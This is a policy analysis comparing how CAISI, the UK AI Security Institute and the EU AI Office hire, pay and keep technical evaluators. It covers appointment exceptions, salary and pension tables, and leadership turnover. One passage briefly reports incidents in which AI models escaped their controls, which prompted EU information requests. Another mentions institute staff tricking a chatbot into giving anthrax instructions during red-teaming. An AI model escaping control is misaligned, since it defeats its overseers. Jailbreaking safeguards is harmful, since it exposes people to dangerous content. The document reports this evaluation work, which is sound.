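The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials told it that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same plan or a milder version of it. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions, and nobody appears to have named the three officials or confirmed that they moved. CAISI formally remains part of NIST.

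If the three did move, they would have transferred rather than resigned, but the loss to the team could be similar. CAISI is small, and Transformer reported in July that the British institute had more than three times as many staff. Losing three senior people would hurt a team of that size, particularly if they were the ones who assessed candidates and checked results. The Associated Press mentioned departures from CAISI without giving a number.

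Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's findings or soften them to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The June halt partly supports this fear, since Cairncross reportedly took part in it and would now be one of the two people supervising CAISI's leaders. However, none of these accounts describes anyone altering a result.

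Others expect CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps money. There is a good case that it will gain prominence. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government's export controls took the model offline, yet the centre had little influence on the decision. Its leaders would be unlikely to have less influence if they worked beside the president's advisers. Working closely with political leaders needn't stop a testing body from publishing, either. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of AISI, advises the British prime minister on AI, and AISI still publishes its findings.

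The case for more money is weaker because Congress sets the budget. White House support would help, and Kratsios already wants more resources for CAISI. But about $5 million of CAISI's roughly $15 million this year is a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The centre will have to replace that money just to stay the same size, so candidates have reason to ask how long funding for their posts will last.

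The move would probably attract some researchers who want to influence decisions, since they might gladly work for people who speak to the president. It would probably put off some who hope to build a reputation for impartial testing, because the next administration or a rival lab might regard them as political appointees. CAISI needs researchers who care about that reputation if outsiders are to trust its results.

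Khanna gave Lutnick until September 1 to explain the changes of director and the halt in publication, but he wrote as a member of the minority. When Democrats take both chambers in January, their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. CAISI may not be their first priority, though. Lau and colleagues list Nvidia, chip exports, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal surveillance tools among the Democrats' oversight plans, but don't mention the centre.

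## How the UK AI Security Institute hires and pays its technical staff

CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, competes for the same researchers and has grown much larger. It had around 250 staff by March 2026, according to *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advertisement published under its old name, the AI Safety Institute. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so civil service rules on competition and pay apply to it. But the regulator of civil service recruitment lets AISI appoint people without open competition, and AISI pays its technical staff an allowance that nearly doubles some of their civil service salaries. Neither arrangement appears to have needed a new act of Parliament.

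### Appointments without open competition

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants on merit after fair and open competition. Section 12 lets the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, make exceptions to that requirement. According to the Commission's *Exceptions*, it can do so only when the needs of the civil service justify it or when the exception lets the civil service join a government employment scheme. The Commission has set out ten categories of exception under these grounds, including secondments, highly specialist skills and temporary appointments.

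Departments can usually make temporary appointments of up to two years on their own authority, according to Civil Service World's *Appointments row*. They need the Commission's prior approval if the post is at director level (pay band 2 of the senior civil service) or above, or if the salary reaches the minimum for that band, whatever the rank of the job. The salary rule affects AISI because the allowance can raise a research engineer's salary to a director's level. AISI would have had to seek approval separately for each engineer paid that much.

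In 2024, AISI told the Civil Service Commission that the people it wanted to hire were used to going from application to first day at work in one week, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). DSIT also argued that it had to build the team quickly and couldn't find the necessary AI skills elsewhere in government. In response, the Commission piloted "class approvals".

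A class approval covers a type of role. The department and the Commission agree on the conditions first, including what kind of job it is and how AISI will assess candidates. AISI can then appoint several people without knowing in advance who they will be and without asking about each one. DSIT reports the appointments at regular intervals, and the Commission checks that AISI has kept to the conditions. The Commission started with a small number of appointments and raised DSIT's allowance as AISI's reporting improved, an approach it calls "earned autonomy". (The Commission also grants bulk approvals, which cover a group of people whom the department has already named.)

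The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments, each approved for 24 months. Its stated period is April to September 2025, but six of the 15 are dated late October. The jobs include head of alignment, head of testing, senior research scientist, several engineering posts and chief information security officer. The total for the period may be higher, because the list omits people whose names the Commission withheld and anyone paid less than the pay band 2 minimum.

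The Commission reports that it has extended the class approach to other organisations since the pilot, but AISI is the only body on the same list using it to employ people directly. The other 18 of the list's 33 appointments are secondments, in which a person usually remains employed by another organisation. The secondees include lawyers at the competition regulator, academics at the Foreign Office and an adviser on school improvement.

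The Commission doesn't appear to have published how long AISI takes to hire, with or without class approvals, so it is hard to tell how much time all this saves. The one-week norm is AISI's account of what candidates expect, and the Commission gives no data to support it. AISI's own process is unlikely to fit into a week. In August 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised for research engineers and gave applicants 72 hours for a coding test. Up to five more stages followed, including a take-home test and an interview about the candidate's answers.

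AISI probably saves time because it doesn't have to wait for the regulator to consider each expensive appointment and can assess applicants as they arrive. In the 2024 recruitment round, it reviewed applications continuously and reserved the right to close the vacancy early. In an ordinary competition, recruiters normally wait until the closing date and then compare everyone who applied.

AISI can skip the open competition, but it has to test the people it appoints, because the Commission made technical and behavioural interviews a condition. American direct hire is nearly the opposite, since it keeps the public notice and drops the scored assessment. The British approach looks better for an evaluation team, because a coding test and a discussion of the results show much more about whether someone can build a sound evaluation than a check of minimum qualifications does. AISI's 2024 application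 also asked candidates which technical projects the government most needed to undertake in the next few months and how they would advance them. This is a fair test of research judgement, and NIST's form has no similar question.

### The Commission's defence and its critics

Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, says the Commission helped AISI by applying its principles with judgement and flexibility, "not by lowering standards". The Commission cites the interviews, its monitoring and the publication of names as evidence that safeguards remain.

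The general objection to exceptions is that a minister or manager can use them to hire friends. In 2024, soon after Labour won the general election, critics accused the new government of giving civil service jobs to people with links to the party. The Commission launched a review of the exceptional appointments that departments had made on their own authority in July and August. DSIT's *Response* to questions about its own appointments reported three in August, all below the senior civil service, and said that many of the department's recent exceptions were for technical staff at AISI.

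The Commission was largely satisfied with what departments had done, but it made six recommendations, including better records and a clear justification for each exception. When it followed up in December 2025, it judged that only about half of the organisations had fully carried them out. Its audits for 2024–25 found 234 breaches of the recruitment rules, up from 71 the year before, a rise the Civil Service Commission (2025) attributes to more thorough auditing. Common breaches included failing to get prior approval for highly paid exceptions, according to Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?*. AISI now has this approval for whole types of role, and there is no sign that it was among the organisations that broke the rules.

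Departments made 4,498 exceptions in 2024–25, or 7.4% of all appointments, little changed from 7.1% the year before. *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025) reports that the Commission considered 176 cases at pay band 2 or above between January and November 2025. AISI's 15 are few by comparison, although the 176 may leave out class appointments, because the Commission doesn't consider them one by one.

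The accusation of cronyism fits AISI poorly. AISI advertises many of its jobs publicly, and someone who has passed a coding test and several interviews has had to prove more than most political appointees. It was also candid about the 2024 vacancy, which it labelled "Temporary (not fair and open)".

DSIT justified the exceptions by saying it needed highly specialised AI skills that it couldn't find in government. That reason is convincing for a head of alignment, but less so for a software engineer or a chief information security officer, because other parts of government employ both and usually recruit them through ordinary competition. AISI may need to hire faster for those posts too, but DSIT's stated reason doesn't explain why.

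AISI also seeks out candidates at conferences and in the AI safety community, which is small enough that many of its members know each other. An evaluation body that recruits from a single community could hire staff who worry about the same risks and overlook others. Open competition gives outsiders a better chance, though it wouldn't eliminate this problem. The Commission's safeguards cover how AISI assesses candidates, but the Commission doesn't mention how widely AISI looks for them.

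The Commission is defending its own decision, and its account reports success without giving figures on how quickly appointees were hired or how well they perform. Still, an outside regulator set the conditions, and the names of the best-paid appointees are public. The American bill for fifteen specially paid experts includes neither safeguard.

### Base salary plus allowance

AISI advertises technical jobs at five levels, numbered 3 to 7, each with a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, the allowance is ordinary pay that staff receive with the rest of their salary and can spend as they like.

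These jobs are outside the government's pay framework for digital, data and technology (DDaT) staff. AISI explains in many of its job advertisements that this is because the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures. It sets each person's level by the scope of the role and their experience, and its recruitment team explains the benchmarking to candidates.

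The current pay figures come from the AI Security Institute (AISI) job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed in September 2026. The table compares them with the base salaries AISI advertised before June 2026 and adds the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of base salary.

| Level | Total pay | Earlier base | Current base | Current allowance | Pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
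| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

At level 7, the allowance makes up 49% of the £145,000 total pay, and it isn't pensionable. The government contributes 28.97% of the remaining £74,605 to the employee's pension, or about £21,600 a year. If the whole £145,000 counted, it would contribute about £42,000, so it saves about £20,400 a year. The employee gets a smaller pension than their total pay suggests, because the civil service scheme is a defined-benefit one that bases pensions on pensionable pay. This matters little to someone who stays for two years but a lot to someone who might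 make a career at AISI.

Under this rule, a researcher can receive a smaller pension contribution than a lower-paid colleague. AISI advertised the job of deputy director for talent and operations, who leads the recruitment of these researchers, at £81,000 to £117,800. At the bottom of that range, the pension contribution is £23,465, more than a level 7 researcher receives on £145,000, because the deputy director's whole salary counts towards it.

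Candidates could easily misunderstand the pension. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, advertised in April 2026, lists a pension contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the full salary. The same percentage of the £42,495 base salary would be about £12,300. *Research Engineer, AISI*, advertised the same month, lists the same contribution. The figure is probably a mistake in a shared template, since the 2024 advertisement and AISI's notices from June 2026 onwards apply the percentage to base salary only.

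### The same totals for two years

AISI has not raised total pay at levels 4 to 6 since 2024. Its 2024 advertisement and its notices of April and September 2026 all offered £85,000 to £135,000 across those three levels. The pay bands for level 3 have also stayed the same since IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* listed them in 2025.

Between April and June 2026, AISI raised the advertised base salary by 11.4% at level 4, 10.4% at level 5 and 8.5% at level 6. The new figures were in force by June, when AISI advertised for a *Research Engineer* on its societal impacts team. But AISI cut the allowance by the same number of pounds. At level 6, £5,835 moved from the allowance to the base, so a new recruit's monthly pay stayed the same and the only gain was about £1,700 a year in pension contributions. At level 7, the pension contribution had been about £19,900 on the earlier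 base, when the allowance was £76,230.

The allowance therefore tops up the base salary to a fixed total. When the base salary rises, as it does for other civil servants, the allowance falls by the same amount. AISI may have treated existing staff more generously than the advertised bands suggest, but it doesn't appear to have published anything on this.

Inflation reduced the value of the pay bands. If prices rose by 3–4% a year, roughly the British rate in 2025, the top of level 6 would have had to rise from £135,000 to between £143,000 and £146,000 over the two years to August 2026 to keep up. A researcher would have needed a promotion to level 7 to match the real value of the top of level 6 in 2024. OpenAI, by contrast, sharply raised its pay for one cybersecurity post within a few months in 2026.

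The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) states that senior technical staff generally earn £105,000 to £145,000, but that AISI would consider paying more to someone leading a research team. How much more it has paid is not publicly known.

An AISI package of £145,000 is worth about $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound. That is nearly the same as the maximum for CAISI's Frontier Assessment post and about half the minimum of OpenAI's latest range for cybersecurity researchers. The offer is more competitive within Britain, where salaries are generally lower and a London researcher may be comparing it with a university post. When AISI hires people from Anthropic or OpenAI, it does so without matching their pay.

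Budget is a bigger difference between AISI and CAISI. AISI's budget is around $80 million a year, according to a comparison by the Associated Press, while CAISI's appropriation is $10 million. If AISI had 100 technical staff and paid each of them £145,000 plus the pension contribution, the cost would be £16.7 million, or about $22 million, before payroll taxes. That is more than twice CAISI's appropriation.

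### Who came, and what they publish

In August 2025, AISI said its technical team had 100 people. It now says the team has more than 100, so perhaps two-fifths of its staff do technical work. The rest work on policy, operations and strategy, and some of them came from the prime minister's office and the national security agencies.

The institute has recruited several well-known people. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became a research director at AISI and then its chief scientist. Adam Beaumont, who took over as interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, described the institute as a model for other countries. Its reporter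 watched four staff members use an algorithm they had written to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax.

AISI's April 2026 advertisement for research scientists made research excellence an essential requirement, shown by peer-reviewed papers, technical reports or something equivalent, and listed publishing results among the duties. AISI also sought research engineers that month on the same pay, but required strong software engineering and treated published research as only desirable.

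AISI has described how its misuse team, which attacks the safeguards on frontier models, divides work between scientists and engineers. Scientists usually choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions. They typically show that they can do this through a strong publication record. Engineers build the systems that make the experiments possible and are responsible for their speed, reliability and reproducibility. Staff can alternate between the two roles. Dividing the work this way is a sensible way to get both skills into a team without requiring both from every applicant.

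AISI's misuse team has published on automated attacks, data poisoning, the misuse of AI agents and the filtering of training data. Other AISI researchers published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. The institute has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro covered more than cyber capability, so the two results don't contradict each other. Readers who distrust an American agency's assessment of a Chinese model can compare it with a British one.

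These examples show that AISI's staff can publish serious research, including in a leading journal. They don't show how much each researcher produces, and AISI also does unpublished work for companies and ministers.

### Why its leaders think it grew

Leung gives much of the credit to the hiring route. She says that working closely with the Commission let AISI compete for people who are in demand worldwide. This is plausible, but she said it in the Commission's own article, where she was unlikely to criticise it.

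Irving described the attractions of the job in *Why I joined AISI* (2024), arguing that coordination on AI was important and that too few people were working on it. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he was leaving, he adds that he had expected to give up technical safety research when he left DeepMind, because he thought most of it belonged inside the companies. He now calls that view wrong. Some experiments do need the largest training runs or full access to a model's internals, but he found far more worth doing outside the labs than he had assumed, and he thinks the labs' own safety teams follow a fairly narrow set of strategies.

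He also says that when a government team uses the freedom it has to produce results, officials tend to give it more, and he thinks this has reduced friction with the rest of government. In the Commission's account of the class approvals, a larger allowance likewise followed a small pilot and good reporting. Both accounts come from people with a stake in AISI's success, but they describe different parts of government and agree on how a team earns trust. That trust takes some stability to develop, and CAISI, with its changes of leadership, had little chance to build it in 2026.

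AISI also advertises benefits that the labs can't easily match or that CAISI doesn't mention, including direct contact with the prime minister's office, research without commercial pressure, access to several companies' models before release, and opportunities to publish. It can also hire technical staff of almost any nationality. Nobody has measured how much each of these advantages matters. But AISI's pay is close to CAISI's in dollars, so these advantages and AISI's larger budget probably explain more of the difference between the two bodies than the allowance does.

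### Fixed terms and departures

The exceptions that make AISI's hiring easier also limit how long people can stay. All 15 appointments on the Commission's 2025 list are for 24 months, and the 2024 vacancy was for 12 to 24 months. If the listed terms began around the dates DSIT reported them, they will end between April and October 2027. These jobs pay enough that AISI needs the Commission's approval to extend any of them. A temporary employee could also win a permanent post through open competition, and one of the Commission's ten categories lets departments make some temporary appointees permanent. Otherwise, AISI will have to replace its head of testing, its head of alignment and several engineers during that period of about six months, assuming they are all still there.

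Some recruits, such as people on leave from a university, may prefer a two-year term, and AISI asks for a commitment of only 12 months. But large evaluations take time to build, and the person who knows why a test works as it does may leave before the test needs its first major revision.

AISI doesn't appear to publish a resignation rate, so the evidence on retention comes from individual departures. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of AISI's creators, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser. In March 2025, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* page listed six leaders. By November 2026, at least three had left those posts. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont had replaced the director, Oliver Ilott, and AISI described Irving and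 Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor who had been a research director, as former staff.

AISI lost half of its leadership team in twenty months, which is a lot, but the circumstances were much calmer than at CAISI. Irving left to return to the San Francisco area for family reasons. He called AISI his favourite job so far, stayed on as an adviser and invited experienced researchers to apply for his position. There is no report that ministers removed any of the three.

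Irving also wrote that he would start a nonprofit for alignment research. This was very probably Sequent, which began in June 2026 and was later renamed Resolution. Its founders' announcement, *Sequent*, says the nonprofit drew researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, another research group. If so, AISI lost several alignment specialists at about the same time as its chief scientist. The nonprofit soon received a large grant, and in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* it said it would pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities but would not match the labs' equity.

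Well-funded nonprofits pose a different kind of competition from the one AISI's pay policy was meant to meet. A researcher who turned down a lab's salary to work in the public interest has shown that money isn't her main concern. Nonprofits can offer her a similar purpose, the freedom to publish and higher pay, without fixed civil service pay bands. They can't offer the government's access to ministers or unreleased models, so people who want to run official evaluations still have a reason to stay at AISI.

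AISI's leaders seem to think their current offer is inadequate. In 2026, AISI advertised for a pay and reward lead to work on the technical allowance, retention and "non-standard reward approaches". It described these as top priorities for its director and chief technology officer, and wanted the recruit to help it hire and keep scarce specialists. The job paid £44,620 with no allowance, which was less than the base salary of a level 4 researcher.

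AISI listed no open technical roles on November 23, 2026, two months after the misuse team's vacancy closed, so hiring more people was evidently not urgent in every month. The institute may have been between recruitment rounds or have filled the posts it could afford.

A general pay rise would be fairly cheap. If AISI has 100 technical staff earning an average of £110,000, a 10% rise would cost £1.1 million a year, around 2% of its budget, and would restore roughly the purchasing power lost to inflation since 2024. Getting agreement would probably be harder. AISI's pay lead has to work with DSIT and other parts of government, and its deputy director has to deal with the Treasury. Treasury officials have to consider what engineers in other departments, who don't receive the allowance, will ask for in response.

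## How the EU AI Office recruits its technical staff

Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, test the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). CAISI and AISI, the American and British centres, lack these powers and depend much more on companies' cooperation. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it hires evaluators under the same staff rules as the Commission's linguists and economists. Those rules largely determine who can apply, how long they can stay and what they earn.

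### Forty jobs, if the budget allows

In July 2026, the European Commission invited people to express interest in joining the office's enforcement team as contract agents, who are fixed-term staff outside the permanent civil service. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings in 2027 for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The Commission hasn't divided the 40 among these groups, so the number of new evaluators could be far lower.

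Technology specialists would build tests and benchmarks for general-purpose models, run them, and investigate possible breaches of the AI Act alongside lawyers. The Commission wants people from ten fields, including machine learning, software engineering, security, AI safety, computing hardware, auditing and forecasting. Someone who runs model evaluations fits best under AI safety, which also covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and attacks on safeguards. If half of the 40 jobs went to technology specialists, each field would get two people on average. A regulator needs this range of knowledge, but two people can't maintain a large set of evaluations.

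The listed duties don't include publishing research. The Commission also routinely withholds the names of junior staff, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian summary of a Politico report. That may deter evaluators who want to publish under their own names.

Recruits join as "contract staff for auxiliary tasks" on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. The hiring depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034. The EU had not agreed either budget when the Commission issued the call. The long-term budget probably matters because a one-year contract that starts in mid-2027 runs into 2028. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

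Applicants must be EU citizens, which rules out British, American and Indian researchers, even those who already work in Paris or Amsterdam. They also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. Most continental researchers will easily meet this requirement because English counts and they already write their papers in it, but an Irish researcher who speaks only English would not qualify. Applicants must also pass the EPSO CAST, a computer-based multiple-choice test that the European Personnel Selection Office uses to select contract staff for EU institutions.

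### From expression of interest to offer

Applicants for technical jobs at the AI Office must register in the selection office's database for function group IV, the highest of the four groups of contract staff. They must also fill in the AI Office's own form by noon on September 8, 2026. The AI Office can't select applicants who complete only the form.

The office stores the forms and searches them whenever a post becomes vacant. The jobs are for 2027, so she will wait almost four months even if the office wants her in the first week of January, and more than a year if a suitable vacancy doesn't come up until late 2027.

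When a candidate's profile is among the best matches, the office may ask her to take the multiple-choice test, interview her, or do both. Neither invitation commits the Commission to make an offer. She probably takes the test after the longest wait, although she could have taken it in the autumn while the budget was still under discussion. Testing the few dozen strongest candidates early would shorten the last stage without the waste of testing everyone on the list.

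Interviews can take months too. In the 2024 round, applications closed on March 27 and interviews were likely to run from late spring to autumn, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. A candidate interviewed in September would have waited nearly six months. If the 2027 interviews take as long, the Dutch researcher could start more than a year after she filled in the form.

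The Commission doesn't mention a coding exercise or other technical test, though the AI Office's interviewers may well set one. AISI has used both coding tests and take-home tests.

The office can use the database to fill a second or third vacancy from the same forms without advertising again, much as NIST can reuse its applications. But the list goes out of date quickly because the best people on it will keep getting other offers. It will have fewer useful names by late 2027, when the office may still have posts to fill.

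The researcher finally gets an offer of a one-year contract, but the Commission still has to see her references and apply its conflict-of-interest rules. She would have to leave her university post and move to Brussels without knowing whether the EU will fund her job in the second year.

### Grades, allowances and EU tax

A contract agent's salary depends mainly on function group and experience. The Commission gave no figures in its 2026 call, but in 2024 artificialintelligenceact.eu published examples of take-home pay in function group IV for someone who moves to Brussels and lives with a partner.

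| Contract agent, 2024 | Approximate net pay per month |
|---|---|
| Two years' experience, no children | €4,180 |
| More than five years' experience, no children | €4,670 |
| More than five years' experience, two children under six | €6,170 |

Having at least three extra years of experience added €490 a month, while having two small children added €1,500. The current amounts should be somewhat higher, since EU salaries normally rise each year. An outstanding evaluator without children therefore takes home much less than an average one with a family, and managers can do little to change this.

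The extra money comes from allowances, including one for family and one for living abroad. The Commission lists none for scarce technical skills, so the office has nothing like AISI's technical talent allowance. EU staff pay tax on their salaries to the EU instead of paying national income tax. Their pay is therefore better than it looks next to an ordinary gross salary, because a Belgian company would have to offer considerably more before tax to leave an employee with €4,670 a month.

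The Commission can also hire temporary agents to fill vacant posts for a set time or do highly specialised work. They are graded on the same scale as permanent administrators, which starts at AD5. In a vacancy notice for a team leader in the AI Office's regulation unit, the European Commission (2025) explained how it would choose the grade. The job was a legal one, but the grading rules apply to temporary agents generally.

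The team leader needed at least five years of legal experience, including four leading or coordinating a team. Even so, an outsider would start at AD5 unless the Commission had or planned a competition in the field at a higher grade. The Commission could offer AD6 or AD7 after considering its own needs, the labour market and the person's experience, but could offer AD8 only in "very exceptional circumstances". A candidate with an offer from a lab could therefore hope to start a grade or two higher, but the Commission couldn't simply match the lab's salary.

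Temporary agents get a first contract of one to three years, with one extension of up to two years, so they can stay for five years at most. They serve nine months of probation. Before considering outsiders, the Commission gives priority to existing EU officials and to people who have passed an EU competition but don't yet have a post. That makes sense when hiring an experienced EU lawyer, but few people in these two groups are likely to have tested a frontier model.

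### Two senior vacancies

The AI Office began work in June 2024 without a lead scientific adviser or a head of its AI safety unit, which evaluates the most capable models. That month, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that the Commission didn't expect to announce either appointment until the summer. One post took about 18 months to fill, and the other took two years.

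The Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser among its existing staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel criticised this in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, arguing that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a suitable scientist already, and that the office would struggle to attract good researchers without a well-qualified leader. They pointed out that the British and American institutes had hired prominent people from AI labs within months.

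The Commission searched internally for a lead scientific adviser for the AI Office, found nobody suitable, and opened the post to outsiders, as MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* reported. It advertised the post in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The job included testing and evaluating general-purpose models, so it was one of the most important technical posts in the office.

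The Commission said it would prefer a candidate from a European country. In 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, but she withdrew after politicians including French President Macron objected to her nationality. EU rules allow the institutions to employ non-Europeans when they need to, but after that dispute few officials would have wanted to use that exception to hire someone who would help judge American AI companies.

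By early August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Advisor at the AI Office. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his research as the verification and control of systems that behave partly at random, including autonomous systems and AI. Verification (checking that a system meets its specification) is relevant to testing. Judging by Oxford's account, he lacks the frontier-lab background that Petropoulos and Reddel admired in the British and American hires, but the people under him can supply some of it.

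About 20 months passed between the advertisement closing and the first reports of his appointment. The dozens of applications suggest that the office's problem wasn't simply a lack of interest. Perhaps few of the applicants were good enough, or the strongest withdrew during the wait. The Commission doesn't appear to have explained the delay.

In June 2024, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, would head the AI Office's safety unit. He evidently didn't take the job, because *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described the post as vacant from the office's creation until that December. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the whole office, ran the unit in the meantime.

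Delescluse started in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and has worked on digital policy for two decades, including on telecoms and mobile roaming charges, but he has no direct experience of AI safety. Knowing how the Commission works is a qualification for leading a unit that has to turn test results into legal action. A researcher might still hesitate to join a safety unit whose head couldn't check her work, particularly in the first half of 2026, when the office also had no lead scientific adviser.

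According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which seems to date from autumn 2025, the safety unit had already recruited Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Wout Schellaert, who had done safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025. All four arrived while the unit had no permanent head, so Petropoulos and Reddel's warning that the vacancies would put off good researchers was too strong.

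### Staff numbers and the new powers

In May 2024, the Commission announced that the office would open with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About a year later, however, Kroet reported that the office had 100 staff and planned to have 140 by the end of 2025. It had more than 125 by the time of Transformer's article.

In 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. She said over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The question followed the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, so Virkkunen was partly defending the office's ability to deal with such models.

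Other counts of the safety unit are slightly lower. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 in late July, and Politico's figure, relayed by tportal, was 37. The difference could come from people leaving (Schellaert is known to have left by then) or from how each source counted vacancies and support staff. Only about a quarter of the office works on the safety of the most advanced models. The rest includes units for robotics, health and innovation.

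The safety unit also shares enforcement with the regulation unit, and together they employed 71 people in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that these two units alone needed at least 200. If the Commission fills all 40 contract jobs and nobody leaves, they will have about 111, or 56% of his minimum. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain set a target of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

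These targets are informed guesses, and the right number of staff depends on how the office uses its powers. The office can make a company hand over its own test results, which takes far fewer people than repeating the tests. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. But officials can't tell whether a company's tests were any good unless some of them know how to run such tests.

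The office has so far used its power to request information, which takes less staff time than testing models. In November 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported that the office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped their controls. The panel contributed questions. The requests show that the current staff can begin enforcement, but not that they could test several new models at once. A company that refuses to supply information or give access to a model risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

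Voss had already said by early October, before the panel contributed those questions, that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). More evaluators would help only partly, because the law limits what the office can do. The newsletter also summarises a New York Times report that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers the July attack on Hugging Face, since the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

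### What critics blame

Pay is the most common explanation for the AI Office's difficulty hiring technical staff. Transformer found recent vacancies there at about $55,000 to $120,000. The top of that range is around 62% of AISI's highest advertised salary, although favourable tax treatment narrows the gap. The labs offer far more. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but aren't competitive for AI experts.

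The evidence that pay hinders recruitment is stronger for senior people than for junior ones. A researcher two years out of a master's degree could live reasonably well on the 2024 net salary, and the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds that year. Someone who already leads a team at a lab would have to take a much larger pay cut.

The office's slow hiring is at least as well documented. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while the office processed their applications. His institute wants stricter AI rules and funds Transformer's publisher, so he isn't a neutral source. But the Commission's timetables support his account, because the 2024 interviews could run until autumn and the 2026 call is for jobs that start in 2027. Faster hiring would also cost much less than matching the labs'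 salaries.

Some critics also blame pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. In its 2025 notice, the European Commission strongly encouraged applications from 15 under-represented countries but promised to choose on merit and reserve no posts for any nationality. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he didn't think there was a fixed requirement, only an unspoken political wish for a varied staff. The 15 countries include Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, so a manager who acted on the encouragement would still have plenty of strong candidates. National balance may slow some appointments, but nobody has shown a case where the office rejected a better evaluator because of it.

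The citizenship rule is a more serious limit. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that very few AI experts have European nationality and that many of them move to the United States for higher pay, though she gave no figures. AISI, by contrast, can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. If the Commission dropped the citizenship condition for evaluators, it could recruit from everyone working in Europe's AI companies and universities. It would then have to decide whether to let an American or Chinese citizen inspect confidential documents from a company in a rival country.

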